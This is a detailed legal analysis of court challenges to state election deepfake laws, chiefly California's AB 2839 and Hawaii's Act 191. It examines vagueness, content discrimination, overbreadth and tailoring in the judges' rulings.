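# Vagueness and First Amendment Challenges to State Election Deepfake Laws

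## The laws, the Harris parody video and the constitutional tests

An election deepfake is realistic, digitally made or altered media, circulated around an election, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Several US states restrict such media by statute. Satirists, a state legislator, a political committee and platforms including X Corp. have sued to stop these laws. They argue mainly that the wording is too vague to obey, which would violate due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, and that the laws suppress political speech protected by the First Amendment. Federal judges have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, on grounds that vary by case.

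The California litigation began with a video by Christopher Kohls, who makes political comedy online under the name "Mr. Reagan" and had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube when he sued. On July 26, 2024, he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", which paired footage from one of the vice president's campaign ads with an AI imitation of her voice that described Harris as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day. His post drew more than 100 million views by Kohls's count, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of California repeats in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Kohls had put the word "parody" in his title, but Musk shared the clip without labeling it as fake, according to Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related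 AI deepfakes*, so people who saw Musk's post could take it for a real campaign ad.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded on X on July 28 that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill "in a matter of weeks" (The Washington Times, 2025). On September 17 he signed two bills. AB 2839 covers people who distribute deceptive election media. AB 2655 requires large online platforms to remove such media after a complaint (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, 2024). Kohls sued the same day. The complaint challenged both laws, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

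Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who wrote AB 2839, argued in a statement from the Office of the Governor of California (2024) that the law was urgently needed with fewer than 50 days left before the general election. She also thought it placed little burden on satirists, telling Fortune (2024), "What we're saying is, hey, just mark that video as digitally altered."

### AB 2839, element by element

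The central prohibition in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applies to any "person, committee, or other entity" that distributes an advertisement or other election communication. An advertisement is a communication that someone has authorized or paid for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. An "election communication" is any other public communication that concerns a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes, including an unpaid post by a private individual.

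The communication must contain "materially deceptive content", which means audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The definition includes deepfakes but is not limited to them. It excludes minor edits that don't change the meaning, such as adjusting brightness or removing background noise.

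Deception is not enough for liability. The content must also satisfy what can be called the harm clause, whose wording varies with the subject:

- For a fake of a candidate, the content must be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate".
- For a fake of an elections official, or of a voting machine, ballot or polling site, it must be reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence in the outcome" of an election contest.
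- For a fake of an elected official, either kind of likely harm will do.

A plaintiff does not have to prove that any harm happened.

AB 2839 also requires the distributor to act "knowingly" and "with malice". Malice here means that the distributor knew the content was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth; it does not require ill will. This requirement gives almost no protection to a person who makes the fake. Kohls, for example, knew that Harris had never spoken those lines. The malice requirement also does not apply to the harm clause, so a speaker who sincerely expects a clip to do a candidate no damage can still be liable if a court finds damage reasonably likely.

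AB 2839's prohibition applies for 120 days before any election in California. It continues until 60 days after the election for content depicting elections officials or voting equipment. Because AB 2839 was an urgency statute, it took effect on signing, when the 120-day period before the November 2024 election had already begun.

Candidates and committees taking part in the election can sue, and so can elections officials, including the Secretary of State, and any "recipient", meaning anyone who sees or hears the content. They may seek damages and a court order against distribution, and a winning plaintiff recovers attorney's fees. The plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, which is higher than the usual standard in civil cases.

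Some speakers can avoid the prohibition by labeling their content. A satire or parody video, for example, is exempt if it carries the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." Candidates who make fakes of themselves need a shorter label saying only that the media has been manipulated. In both cases, the text must be at least as large as any other text on screen and stay up for the whole video. In audio, a speaker must read the label aloud at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in longer recordings. Broadcasters and news publications have their own exceptions, which generally require them to tell the audience that the content is not authentic.

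The court ruled on this wording, which is no longer in force. Newsom signed a rewrite, AB 502, on September 19, 2026, and LegiScan's *CA AB502* shows that it too carried an urgency clause. The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) drops the harm clause. The test for candidates is now whether the content "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions" or would matter to the public's trust in how an election is run or how it comes out. The period covered before an election shrinks from 120 days to 30, and the period afterwards, for elections officials and equipment, shrinks from 60 days to 38. The person depicted in the fake can now sue, as candidates, committees and elections officials still can, but a "recipient" no longer can. Satire that a reasonable person would recognize as satire no longer needs a label. The definitions of malice and of materially deceptive content are unchanged.

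### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

The other three states set different limits. Minnesota made the conduct a crime in 2023 and amended the offense in 2024. The Minnesota Secretary of State's guide *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes liability for anyone who "knows or should have known" that an item was a deepfake. Under this negligence standard, a person can be guilty through carelessness alone. The policy consultancy MultiState reports that the 2024 amendments replaced "should have known" with "reckless disregard". The 2025 text of *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, in the Minnesota Statutes, confirms that the offender must now know the item is a deepfake or act with reckless disregard about whether it is one.

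Hawaii's Act 191 dates from 2024. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the act's provisions. Montana followed in 2025 with a law that includes an intent requirement in its definition of a deepfake (Montana Code Annotated, *Definitions*, 2025).

| | California (AB 2839, 2024 text) | Minnesota | Hawaii | Montana |
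|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Digitally made or modified media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person | Media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, made substantially by technical means | Digitally made "advertisement" that would lead a reasonable person to believe the false speech or conduct | AI-generated or synthetic media that a reasonable person would take as real, or that gives a fundamentally different impression from the original |
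| **Harm or intent clause** | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an outcome | Intent to injure a candidate or influence an election result | Risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing voting behavior | Intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive a voter |
| **Mental state** | Knowing distribution, with knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | Knowledge or reckless disregard about whether the item is a deepfake | Reckless distribution, in reckless disregard of the risk above | Knew or should have known that the item is a deepfake |
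| **Period** | 120 days before any election; until 60 days after for elections officials and equipment | 90 days before a party nominating convention; from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election | First working day of February in even-numbered years through the general election | Within 60 days of the start of voting |
| **Penalties** | Civil only: injunctions, damages, attorney's fees | Up to 90 days in jail and $1,000; up to 5 years and $10,000 for a repeat within 5 years; convicted candidates forfeit nomination or office | Petty misdemeanor, rising to a class C felony for intent to cause violence; fines, damages, injunctions | Civil penalty, then misdemeanor, then felony (up to 2 years and $5,000); injunctions, damages |
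| **Label exception** | For satire, candidates' fakes of themselves and news outlets | None | For any speaker | For any speaker; satire is exempt without a label |

Several of these differences matter in the lawsuits. California's harm clause depends on a prediction about the content's effect, whatever the speaker intended. Minnesota's depends on the speaker's intent, although an intent to "influence the result of an election" describes most campaign speech. Hawaii's recklessness standard applies to the risk of harm, so speakers have to estimate how their posts might affect voters. Montana still uses the "should have known" standard that Minnesota gave up.

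The laws also reach different speakers. Hawaii's definition of an advertisement covers any communication that identifies a candidate, even by implication, and supports or opposes that candidate, and "distribute" means conveying information "by any means". Montana's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) applies to people and organizations "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor a communication. Under the state's *Penalties* (2025) section, criminal prosecution begins only with a second finding by the commissioner of political practices, who handles campaign complaints. But aggrieved candidates and parties can go to court without waiting for the commissioner, and *Injunctive and civil relief* (2025) allows them up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of actual losses.

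### Vagueness

The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It has two tests, and a law that fails either one is invalid. The law must give fair notice, so that a person of ordinary intelligence can tell what it forbids. It must also guide officials enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement, in which they punish people they dislike and leave others alone. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii takes both tests from the Supreme Court's decisions in *United States v. Williams* (2008) and *FCC v. Fox* (2012).

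Courts apply these tests more strictly when a law restricts speech. Speakers who cannot tell what a law prohibits will usually avoid saying anything close to it, so lawful speech is lost without anyone bringing a case, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Vague wording also lets whoever enforces the law target one side of a political argument, which is the main thing the First Amendment is meant to prevent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022) that vagueness scrutiny is therefore "more stringent" for speech, and that courts should be especially vigilant when the speech is political.

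Even so, the Supreme Court wrote in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) that "perfect clarity and precise guidance have never been required". Statutes use general words, and any general word produces hard cases. If one hard case were enough to void a law, defamation law would be void too. Judges look at whether the law identifies a fact that someone could in principle establish. A recording's authenticity is such a fact, though it may be difficult to prove. It is less obvious that "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects describes one, and much of the argument over AB 2839 concerned that phrase.

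### Overbreadth, strict scrutiny and the two kinds of challenge

Under the First Amendment's overbreadth doctrine, a court may strike down a whole law if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court first works out what activities, by which people, the law regulates. It then compares the applications that violate the First Amendment with those that do not.

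Two invented statutes show how overbreadth differs from vagueness. The first reads, "No one may knowingly use a synthetic voice to give voters a false election date in an unseemly manner." It reaches only deliberate lies about when to vote, which a state can very probably punish, so overbreadth is not the problem. The statute is vague because nobody knows what "unseemly" adds, and a prosecutor could make it mean anything. The second reads, "No one may use a synthetic voice to discuss a candidate in October." This one is clear but overbroad, because it outlaws parody, translated speeches and an advertisement by a candidate who has lost her voice to illness. Real statutes can have both faults, since an uncertain phrase may also extend a law's reach.

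Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message. Laws that favor one side of a debate (viewpoint-based laws) are even more suspect. A content-based law is presumed unconstitutional, and the state must prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive measure would serve the purpose, the legislature must use it instead. Speech does not lose this protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as a generally unprotected category, though established exceptions such as defamation and fraud remain.

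A plaintiff can bring these objections as a facial challenge or an as-applied challenge, and Kohls brought both. A facial challenge attacks the law as written, for everyone it covers, while an as-applied challenge attacks its application to the plaintiff's own speech. As the US District Court for the District of Hawaii explains, the constitutional rule is the same in both, but they differ in how much of the law the plaintiff must show to be invalid.

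### Preliminary injunctions and summary judgment

The stage at which a judge rules affects what the ruling decides. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that blocks enforcement while the case continues. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. The judge predicts the outcome, often from limited evidence. Summary judgment is a final decision without a trial. A judge grants it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles one of them to win. It can lead to a permanent injunction.

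Kohls's case went through both stages. Judge John Mendez granted a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024, fifteen days after the complaint. He found that Kohls was likely to win on free speech grounds, so he did not need to reach the vagueness claim. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, later joined the case. Mendez reached the vagueness claim in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), issued on August 29, 2025. The Hawaii decision of January 30, 2026, in a suit by The Babylon Bee and a local resident, Dawn O'Brien, was also a summary judgment. Montana's case has reached only the preliminary injunction stage. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records an injunction on September 16, 2026, for a political committee that had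 altered candidates' photographs in its flyers.

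## Which statutory words courts found too vague

In October 2024, Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a preliminary injunction without deciding Kohls's vagueness claim. But in the free speech part of the order, he described AB 2839's provisions on elections officials and voting equipment as "lacking any objective metric". He added that almost any altered content could count as harmful if "an arbitrary individual on the internet" decided.

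Mendez turned those comments into a holding on August 29, 2025, when he ruled in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that AB 2839 was void for vagueness on its face. This was a separate ground from the First Amendment violations he had already found. A federal court in Hawaii reached the same result about Act 191 five months later. Both courts objected mainly to the harm clause, and neither held that the idea of a convincing fake was too vague.

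### The harm clause and the open-borders video

The California harm clause covered harm to a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects" and content that may "falsely undermine confidence" in an election outcome. Mendez wrote that both were too subjective because they "inherently rely on value judgments". He gave the example of a satirical AI-generated video in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants. Her base might think better of her for it while voters with other views might take offense and turn against her, so whether the video helps or harms her campaign is "entirely dependent on who sees the ad".

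The example came from the challengers' brief, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), by Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative Christian legal group that represents The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The brief used Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the candidate, but Mendez left out her name.

Part of the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose such a video brings out 300 extra supporters and costs the candidate 200 moderates. If the moderates stay home, her margin improves by 100 votes. If they vote for her opponent instead, it falls by 100. A speaker can't know which will happen before posting, and a court could hardly work it out afterwards, but a law isn't vague just because a fact is hard to prove.

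AB 2839 did not specify what counts as harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects." It could mean a lower chance of winning, or the loss of some group of voters even if the candidate gains more elsewhere. A candidate who is 40 points ahead can lose thousands of votes while her chance of winning stays the same. The same video might also help her in a primary and hurt her in the general election.

It was also unclear whose electoral prospects counted. The statute used the words "a candidate", but the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) paraphrased the clause as harm to "the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects", meaning the person shown in the fake. In a two-person race, anything that helps one candidate harms the other, so the clause, read literally, would cover almost every effective fake of a candidate.

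The clause also set no minimum amount of harm. "Reasonably likely" describes how probable the harm must be, but nothing in AB 2839 indicated how much was enough. The same words could cover a fake that lost a candidate ten votes and one that lost her the election. Mendez cited *Flomo v. Firestone* (2011), in which a federal appeals court described a ban on practices "likely to harm" as "pretty vague", partly because it had "no threshold of actionable harm". *Flomo* gives him limited support, because the court was applying international law in a suit over child labor on a Liberian rubber plantation, not deciding whether a statute violated due process.

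Mendez reasoned that without a measure of harm, any official or recipient could "decide what harms electoral prospects or undermines confidence in an election". He relied on *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political apparel at polling places because it lacked "objective, workable standards". The comparison is imperfect because poll workers applied the apparel ban on the spot, whereas an offended viewer under AB 2839 could only file a lawsuit, and a court would decide whether the evidence of a violation was clear and convincing. Still, defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a speaker who wins, and Alliance Defending Freedom argued that rivals and activists would sue over posts that the law did not cover.

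Several other examples from the litigation are weaker, because AB 2839 would not have reached them whatever the harm clause meant. Alliance Defending Freedom asked whether AI-generated memes of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump were likely to harm a candidate, but the law covered only fakes of candidates, officials and election equipment, and Swift is none of these. The group also cited a Republican National Committee video, "12 Minutes of Democrats Denying Election Results", which showed politicians denying the 2016 results in their own words. The law covered only things that the person shown did not say or do. In 2024 Mendez offered AI-generated estimates of voter turnout as an example, though a bare estimate doesn't depict anyone. The open-borders video is a better test because, if viewers take it for real, only the harm is in doubt.

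### "Materially deceptive content"

Mendez did not base the vagueness holding on the phrase "materially deceptive", although the challengers had attacked it first. Alliance Defending Freedom argued that satirists would have to guess how authentic a parody could look before it broke the law, because a parody has to resemble its original. Fact-checkers had examined dozens of The Babylon Bee's articles. USA Today consulted fifteen sources before it concluded that "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" was satire.

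The same brief included a harder case that involved no AI. During the 2024 campaign, an account run by the Harris campaign posted a clip of JD Vance, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, saying that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip left out his next words, "but not me, and not Donald Trump." Vance had said everything in the clip, but the cut changed what he appeared to admit. AB 2839 exempted minor edits that did not "significantly change" the meaning of the content, so a campaign worker would have had to judge how much change was significant.

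The California Attorney General replied that the definition used a test judges already apply. In defamation cases, courts ask whether a reasonable reader would take a statement as fact. Courts found that a reasonable reader would not do so with a joking photo caption in *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005) or a satirical news article in *Farah v. Esquire* (2013). By the same test, AB 2839 would not cover a *Saturday Night Live* sketch or a movie clip with Trump's face on Superman's body. The Attorney General added that a parody would not fall under the law merely because some people believed it.

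Mendez criticized the definition chiefly for its breadth. He found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, so the definition covered satire as well as fraud. That objection depends on "materially deceptive" having a meaning a judge can apply, because a court needs some idea of what a phrase covers to say that it covers too much protected speech.

Mendez also read the definition more broadly than its text supports. Following a sentence in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief almost word for word, he wrote that content need only "falsely appear . . . authentic" in some respect to violate the law. The ellipsis replaces "to a reasonable person to be an", the words on which the state's defense of the definition depended, and "in some respect" does not appear in the definition. AB 502, the 2026 rewrite, dropped the harm clause and kept this definition.

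### Did AB 2839 cover the Harris video?

At the hearing on August 5, 2025, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 applied to Kohls's Harris video. Mendez treated this as evidence of vagueness. He acknowledged that hard cases at the margin will always exist, but this was the video that had started the lawsuit. He concluded that if it "cannot neatly be categorized", the law's scope is too indeterminate.

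State officials had been more definite at other times. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, Newsom posted on the day he signed AB 2839 that he had "just signed a bill" to make the video illegal in California. Two weeks later the state's lawyers, defending the law in court, wrote that a voter who came across the video could have concluded it was real. By March 2025 the California Attorney General was arguing in a brief that parody usually falls outside the law. The brief also used the Harris video to show why a label had to be on the video itself, since Musk's post had left out Kohls's title, which was the only notice that the ad was a parody. None of these statements directly answers Mendez's question.

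Mendez may have read too much into the lawyer's silence. A careful lawyer might have declined to answer even if the statute were clear, because saying yes would have meant admitting that the law covered a famous piece of political satire, and saying no would have been hard to reconcile with the governor's post.

A more serious problem is that two of the order's conclusions are hard to reconcile. Three pages before discussing vagueness, Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plaintiffs' parody ads of Harris, Newsom and Senator Elizabeth Warren "would violate AB 2839". The ads used AI to reproduce the politicians' voices, showed them saying things they had not said, and lacked the required label. Mendez made this finding to reject the state's argument that the law did not apply to the plaintiffs' work. He then held that no one could tell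 whether the law applied to the Harris video.

The two passages can be partly reconciled. The earlier one deals with authenticity, false words and labels, and does not mention harm, while the later one is mostly about harm. On that reading, the Harris video plainly counts as materially deceptive content, and the open question is whether it was reasonably likely to hurt Harris. But "would violate" is a conclusion about the whole prohibition, so Mendez could not properly reach it without also finding that harm was reasonably likely, a judgment he later called "nebulous and intangible at best".

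The inconsistency matters because the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that people whose conduct a law clearly forbids cannot challenge it as vague when applied to others. If AB 2839 clearly forbade the parody ads, the state could argue that their makers had no vagueness claim. In response, the challengers could cite *Tucson v. City of Seattle* (2024), where the Ninth Circuit allowed facial vagueness challenges to laws that clearly implicate free speech. Mendez did not discuss how the two rules fit together.

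### Defamation and marginal cases

In defending against the vagueness claim, California barely addressed the words on which it lost. The California Attorney General argued that a reasonable person can "easily tell" whether they have digitally altered media and whether it shows one of the listed kinds of content. Both points are largely right, but a speaker also had to predict harm. In the brief's vagueness argument, the state referred to content "likely to cause tangible harms" but didn't explain how anyone would judge that likelihood.

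The state could have relied more on defamation law, which has long dealt with divided audiences. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow, a statement can be defamatory if it would lower someone in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority". By that rule, the open-borders video could harm a candidate's reputation even if her base approved of it. The rule does not help determine whether the video would harm her electoral prospects, because those depend on the total vote, and a minority's lower opinion of her could decide the race or make no difference.

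Mendez did not consider "reputation" and "electoral prospects" separately. In the First Amendment part of his order, however, he distinguished AB 2839 from defamation law on two grounds. He called the statute "speculative and prophylactic" because it applied before anyone had suffered harm, and he called harm to electoral prospects "amorphous". The first ground is a reason to think the law intervened too early, but legislatures can forbid risky conduct in clear terms. The second bears more directly on vagueness, so the holding is persuasive for "electoral prospects" and less so for "reputation". "Undermine confidence" has the same weakness as "electoral prospects", since AB 2839 did not specify whose confidence mattered or how far it had to fall.

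The state also relied on *California Teachers Association v. State Board of Education* (2001), in which the Ninth Circuit held that uncertainty at a law's margins does not justify striking it down on its face if most of its intended applications are clear. AB 2839 had some clear applications. The Legislature's findings describe a fake image of a candidate taking a bribe and a fabricated recording of an elections official admitting that voting machines are insecure, and a speaker would have little trouble seeing the likely harm in either.

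The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that supported the state, raised a related objection. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* pointed out that nobody had ever enforced AB 2839, so a facial ruling would depend on speculation about how it might apply. EPIC was writing about the First Amendment claim, but the point also applies to vagueness. The open-borders video is hypothetical, and California's courts had not had a chance to interpret the harm clause more narrowly.

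These are good reasons for caution, though they don't fully answer Mendez. The Ninth Circuit's *Butcher* decision calls for particular vigilance when a law restricts political speech, and the Legislature clearly had political satire in mind, because AB 2839 included a special label for it. The harm clause could decide whether satirists were liable if they refused the label and their work might pass for real.

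### Mental state and the Hawaii ruling

A mental-state requirement often makes a law less vague, because people who know they are doing the forbidden thing can't easily claim surprise. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), and the California Attorney General invoked the principle to defend AB 2839. But the law's malice requirement concerned only whether the content was false, so it didn't help a satirist who knew a video was fake judge whether the video was likely to hurt a candidate.

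Unlike California's law, Hawaii's Act 191 connected the mental state to the harm by punishing distribution "in reckless disregard of the risk" of hurting a candidate or changing how people vote. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii held on January 30, 2026 that this made the vagueness problem worse, because speakers had to rely on their own assessment of the risk "rather than on clear, objective standards". Enforcement agencies had to make the same assessment, guided only by their own "value judgments and biases", and could use it against viewpoints they disliked. The state had argued that the mental-state requirement limited the law's scope, but the court replied in a footnote that the requirement "unconstitutionally clouds" the central prohibition.

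Taken literally, the first part of this reasoning would make every recklessness law vague, since they all require people to assess risks. Drivers assess risk whenever they pass another car, and they can follow a reckless driving law because everyone recognizes a crash. Act 191 instead concerned the risk to a candidate's electoral prospects. Harm to those prospects is as hard to define in Hawaii as in California, so people couldn't tell what counted as reckless. The court also had a stronger case for demanding precision because Act 191 carried criminal penalties and AB 2839 did not, and courts generally tolerate more vagueness in civil laws.

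The court also grouped the words about "changing the voting behavior of voters" with the vague terms, but they are not obviously vague. Dawn O'Brien, the Hawaii resident who sued with The Babylon Bee, wanted to post AI-generated images opposing Governor Josh Green. She declared that she would intend the images to persuade people not to vote for him, or would recklessly disregard the risk that they would. She understood the words well enough to say that they covered her posts. The better objection to this part of the law is that it covers too much speech, since nearly all campaign speech aims to change how people vote.

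Act 191 applied only to an "advertisement", a term that Hawaii defined broadly but that the court did not find too vague. Hawaii asked the court to narrow the definition to communications that were plainly appeals to vote for or against someone. The court declined because the definition was already unambiguous. It followed *Yamada v. Snipes* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit had found Hawaii's definition "sufficiently precise without a limiting construction". But the court then counted the definition's full breadth against Act 191 under the First Amendment.

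## Content discrimination, overbreadth, compelled labels and the relief granted

AB 2839 would have been struck down even if its wording had been clear. In October 2024, Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found the law content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates, officials and voting, and made the legality of that speech depend on whether it was true. The law was therefore subject to strict scrutiny. In his August 2025 judgment, he found that it also discriminated by viewpoint and speaker.

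### Viewpoint and speaker

Mendez based his viewpoint finding on AB 2839's harm clause, which penalized fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, but not fakes that helped a candidate or built confidence. The law allowed a fake of a candidate pulling a child out of a river but penalized one of her walking past the child, although both deceive voters. Mendez called this distinction the "essence of viewpoint discrimination", borrowing from *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks.

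Mendez did not consider that the harm clause, as worded, could also protect the candidate's opponents. On that reading, the river rescue could be unlawful too, and much of the one-sidedness would disappear.

Hawaii's Act 191 was less one-sided, because it also covered fakes that risked changing how people vote in either direction. Judge Park of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii therefore found no viewpoint discrimination on the face of the law. She predicted in a footnote that enforcement would discriminate by viewpoint, since "nobody will sue" over a fake that works in their favor. But an opponent would have good reason to sue over a fake that flatters their rival, and Act 191 allowed any candidate who was likely to be injured to seek an injunction. Park's finding that the law discriminated by content and speaker is better supported, because Hawaii conceded that the law regulated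 speech by subject matter and distinguished between speakers.

California's law favored broadcasters and candidates who made fakes of themselves, because both could publish with a label. Broadcasters and internet sites were also exempt from damages. Mendez wrote that other speakers, "such as Plaintiffs", were "categorically barred", but this overstates the difference, because satirists also had a label exception. Among the other speakers, only people who made non-satirical fakes of someone else had no such exception.

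### Defamation, fraud and impersonation

California's first argument, in 2024, was that the First Amendment did not protect the speech AB 2839 restricted. It said the law covered only knowing falsehoods that caused tangible harm, which the Supreme Court's *Alvarez* decision leaves states free to punish. Mendez replied that the harms mentioned in *Alvarez* were established ones, such as invasion of privacy, lying to government officials and impersonating a government officer, and did not include harm to "electoral integrity."

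Mendez also relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to argue that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That argument is weaker because, although *Sullivan* rules out libel suits on behalf of the government itself, it allows an official to recover for defamation if the speaker had the mental state that AB 2839 called malice. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could therefore be defamatory under *Sullivan*. Mendez did not repeat the argument in 2025.

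In its 2025 judgment, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California compared the elements of AB 2839 more closely with those of defamation and fraud. AB 2839 required less than defamation law does, since likely harm was enough. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured, and AB 2839 required neither. Mendez thought the biggest difference was in who could sue, with AB 2839 allowing almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar". A defamation plaintiff has to be the person harmed, but under AB 2839 anyone who received the content could sue even a person who had merely republished it.

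EPIC offered California a different comparison, likening AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and misappropriating a person's image and likeness. This comparison suits deepfakes better than defamation does, because a cloned voice attributes words to someone who never said them, whether or not the words are damaging. Mendez answered in one sentence, noting that EPIC conceded that "AB 2839 sweeps more broadly" than those laws. The concession hurt the state because a law that goes beyond an unprotected category has to justify the excess. He did not resolve whether a statute that stayed within the limits of impersonation law would survive.

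### A compelling interest and the alternatives to a ban

Both judges accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. Mendez cited the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a fake Joe Biden voice told people not to vote. He also accepted research showing that deepfakes can confuse voters, keep some from voting and erode trust in results. Hawaii had less evidence, and Park found no sign that its legislature had considered any actual deepfake. Park also found no study supporting the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to election violence, but accepted the expert evidence on trust and turnout as sufficient.

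The laws failed on tailoring. On that issue, the parties disagreed most about counterspeech, meaning corrections and replies. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes and Grok, both already used at scale on X. Community Notes lets users write corrections that appear under misleading posts, and Grok is a chatbot that people can ask to check a claim. Mendez concluded that California had "no substantial evidence" that such alternatives were unworkable.

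That conclusion depends heavily on the burden of proof. Wide use of a tool doesn't show that it changes what voters believe, and neither of these tools can attach a correction to a phone call. The Hawaii plaintiffs brought better evidence. Their expert cited studies in which crowdsourced fact-checking reduced both engagement with misinformation and its spread, and argued that written falsehoods are as convincing and sticky as deepfakes and spread as fast. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching voters to spot fakes helps, but the state's expert objected, mainly because it would cost more than a ban. Park rejected that objection because the Supreme Court does not let a state "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

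*Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats Park's finding on counterspeech as a lesson for legislators. That finding may be the least secure part of her tailoring analysis. She wrote in her order that a judge deciding summary judgment doesn't weigh evidence, yet she found counterspeech viable "despite the competing evidence". Both sides had told her that no material facts were in dispute, which reduces the problem. Her finding on existing laws is stronger, because Hawaii already prohibited knowingly false information about when, where and how to vote, and the state offered no evidence that this law and defamation suits were inadequate.

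Mendez went further than Park and described several narrower laws that California could have tried:

- a ban on false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- a ban on demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting;
- a right to sue only for candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed.

He added that the state could pay for public education about AI or set up committees to combat deceptive election content.

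The first two would cover the Biden robocalls, though a new law may not have been necessary for those. Monforton and Schulman (2026) pointed out for the Montana plaintiffs, in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, that New Hampshire indicted the political consultant behind the calls for felony voter suppression. But a jury acquitted him in 2025, so it is doubtful that the case proves existing law is enough.

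None of the three would stop a fake bribery video that appears the weekend before an election. The candidate could sue for defamation, but only after people had voted. Mendez's 2024 order quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927), which says the remedy is more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. There is time during most of AB 2839's 120-day period. The counterspeech argument would have been weaker against a ban limited to the last few days, but neither of Mendez's orders discusses one.

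### Overbreadth

California argued that even a flawed law should survive a facial challenge if its constitutional applications outweigh its unconstitutional ones, the comparison the Supreme Court required in *Moody v. NetChoice*. In October 2024, Mendez accepted that framework and applied it in one sentence, writing that the law's legitimate sweep "pales in comparison" to its unconstitutional applications.

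By August 2025, Mendez thought he didn't need to weigh AB 2839's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones. He reasoned from *Iancu* that a law favoring one viewpoint does so every time it is applied, so every application has the same defect. This is true even if some of the speech is unprotected. For example, a state that can punish defamation still can't single out defamation of Republicans. This reasoning also answers EPIC's objection that a facial ruling on an unenforced law is speculative, because a judge can see the bias in the text without imagining future cases. Mendez added that AB 2839 would fail the comparison anyway.

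*Iancu* was about viewpoint, though, and Mendez applied it to laws that single out topics as well. Park wrote that the case law was "less clear" for laws that discriminate only by content and speaker, so she carried out the *Moody* comparison "in an abundance of caution". The Ninth Circuit addressed the question in *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen* (2026), a challenge to Montana's restrictions on drag performances. According to the passages that Monforton and Schulman quote, if a content-based law fails strict scrutiny, "the analysis ends" and the state cannot enforce it against anyone. Under that rule, Mendez's result would stand even if he was wrong about viewpoint.

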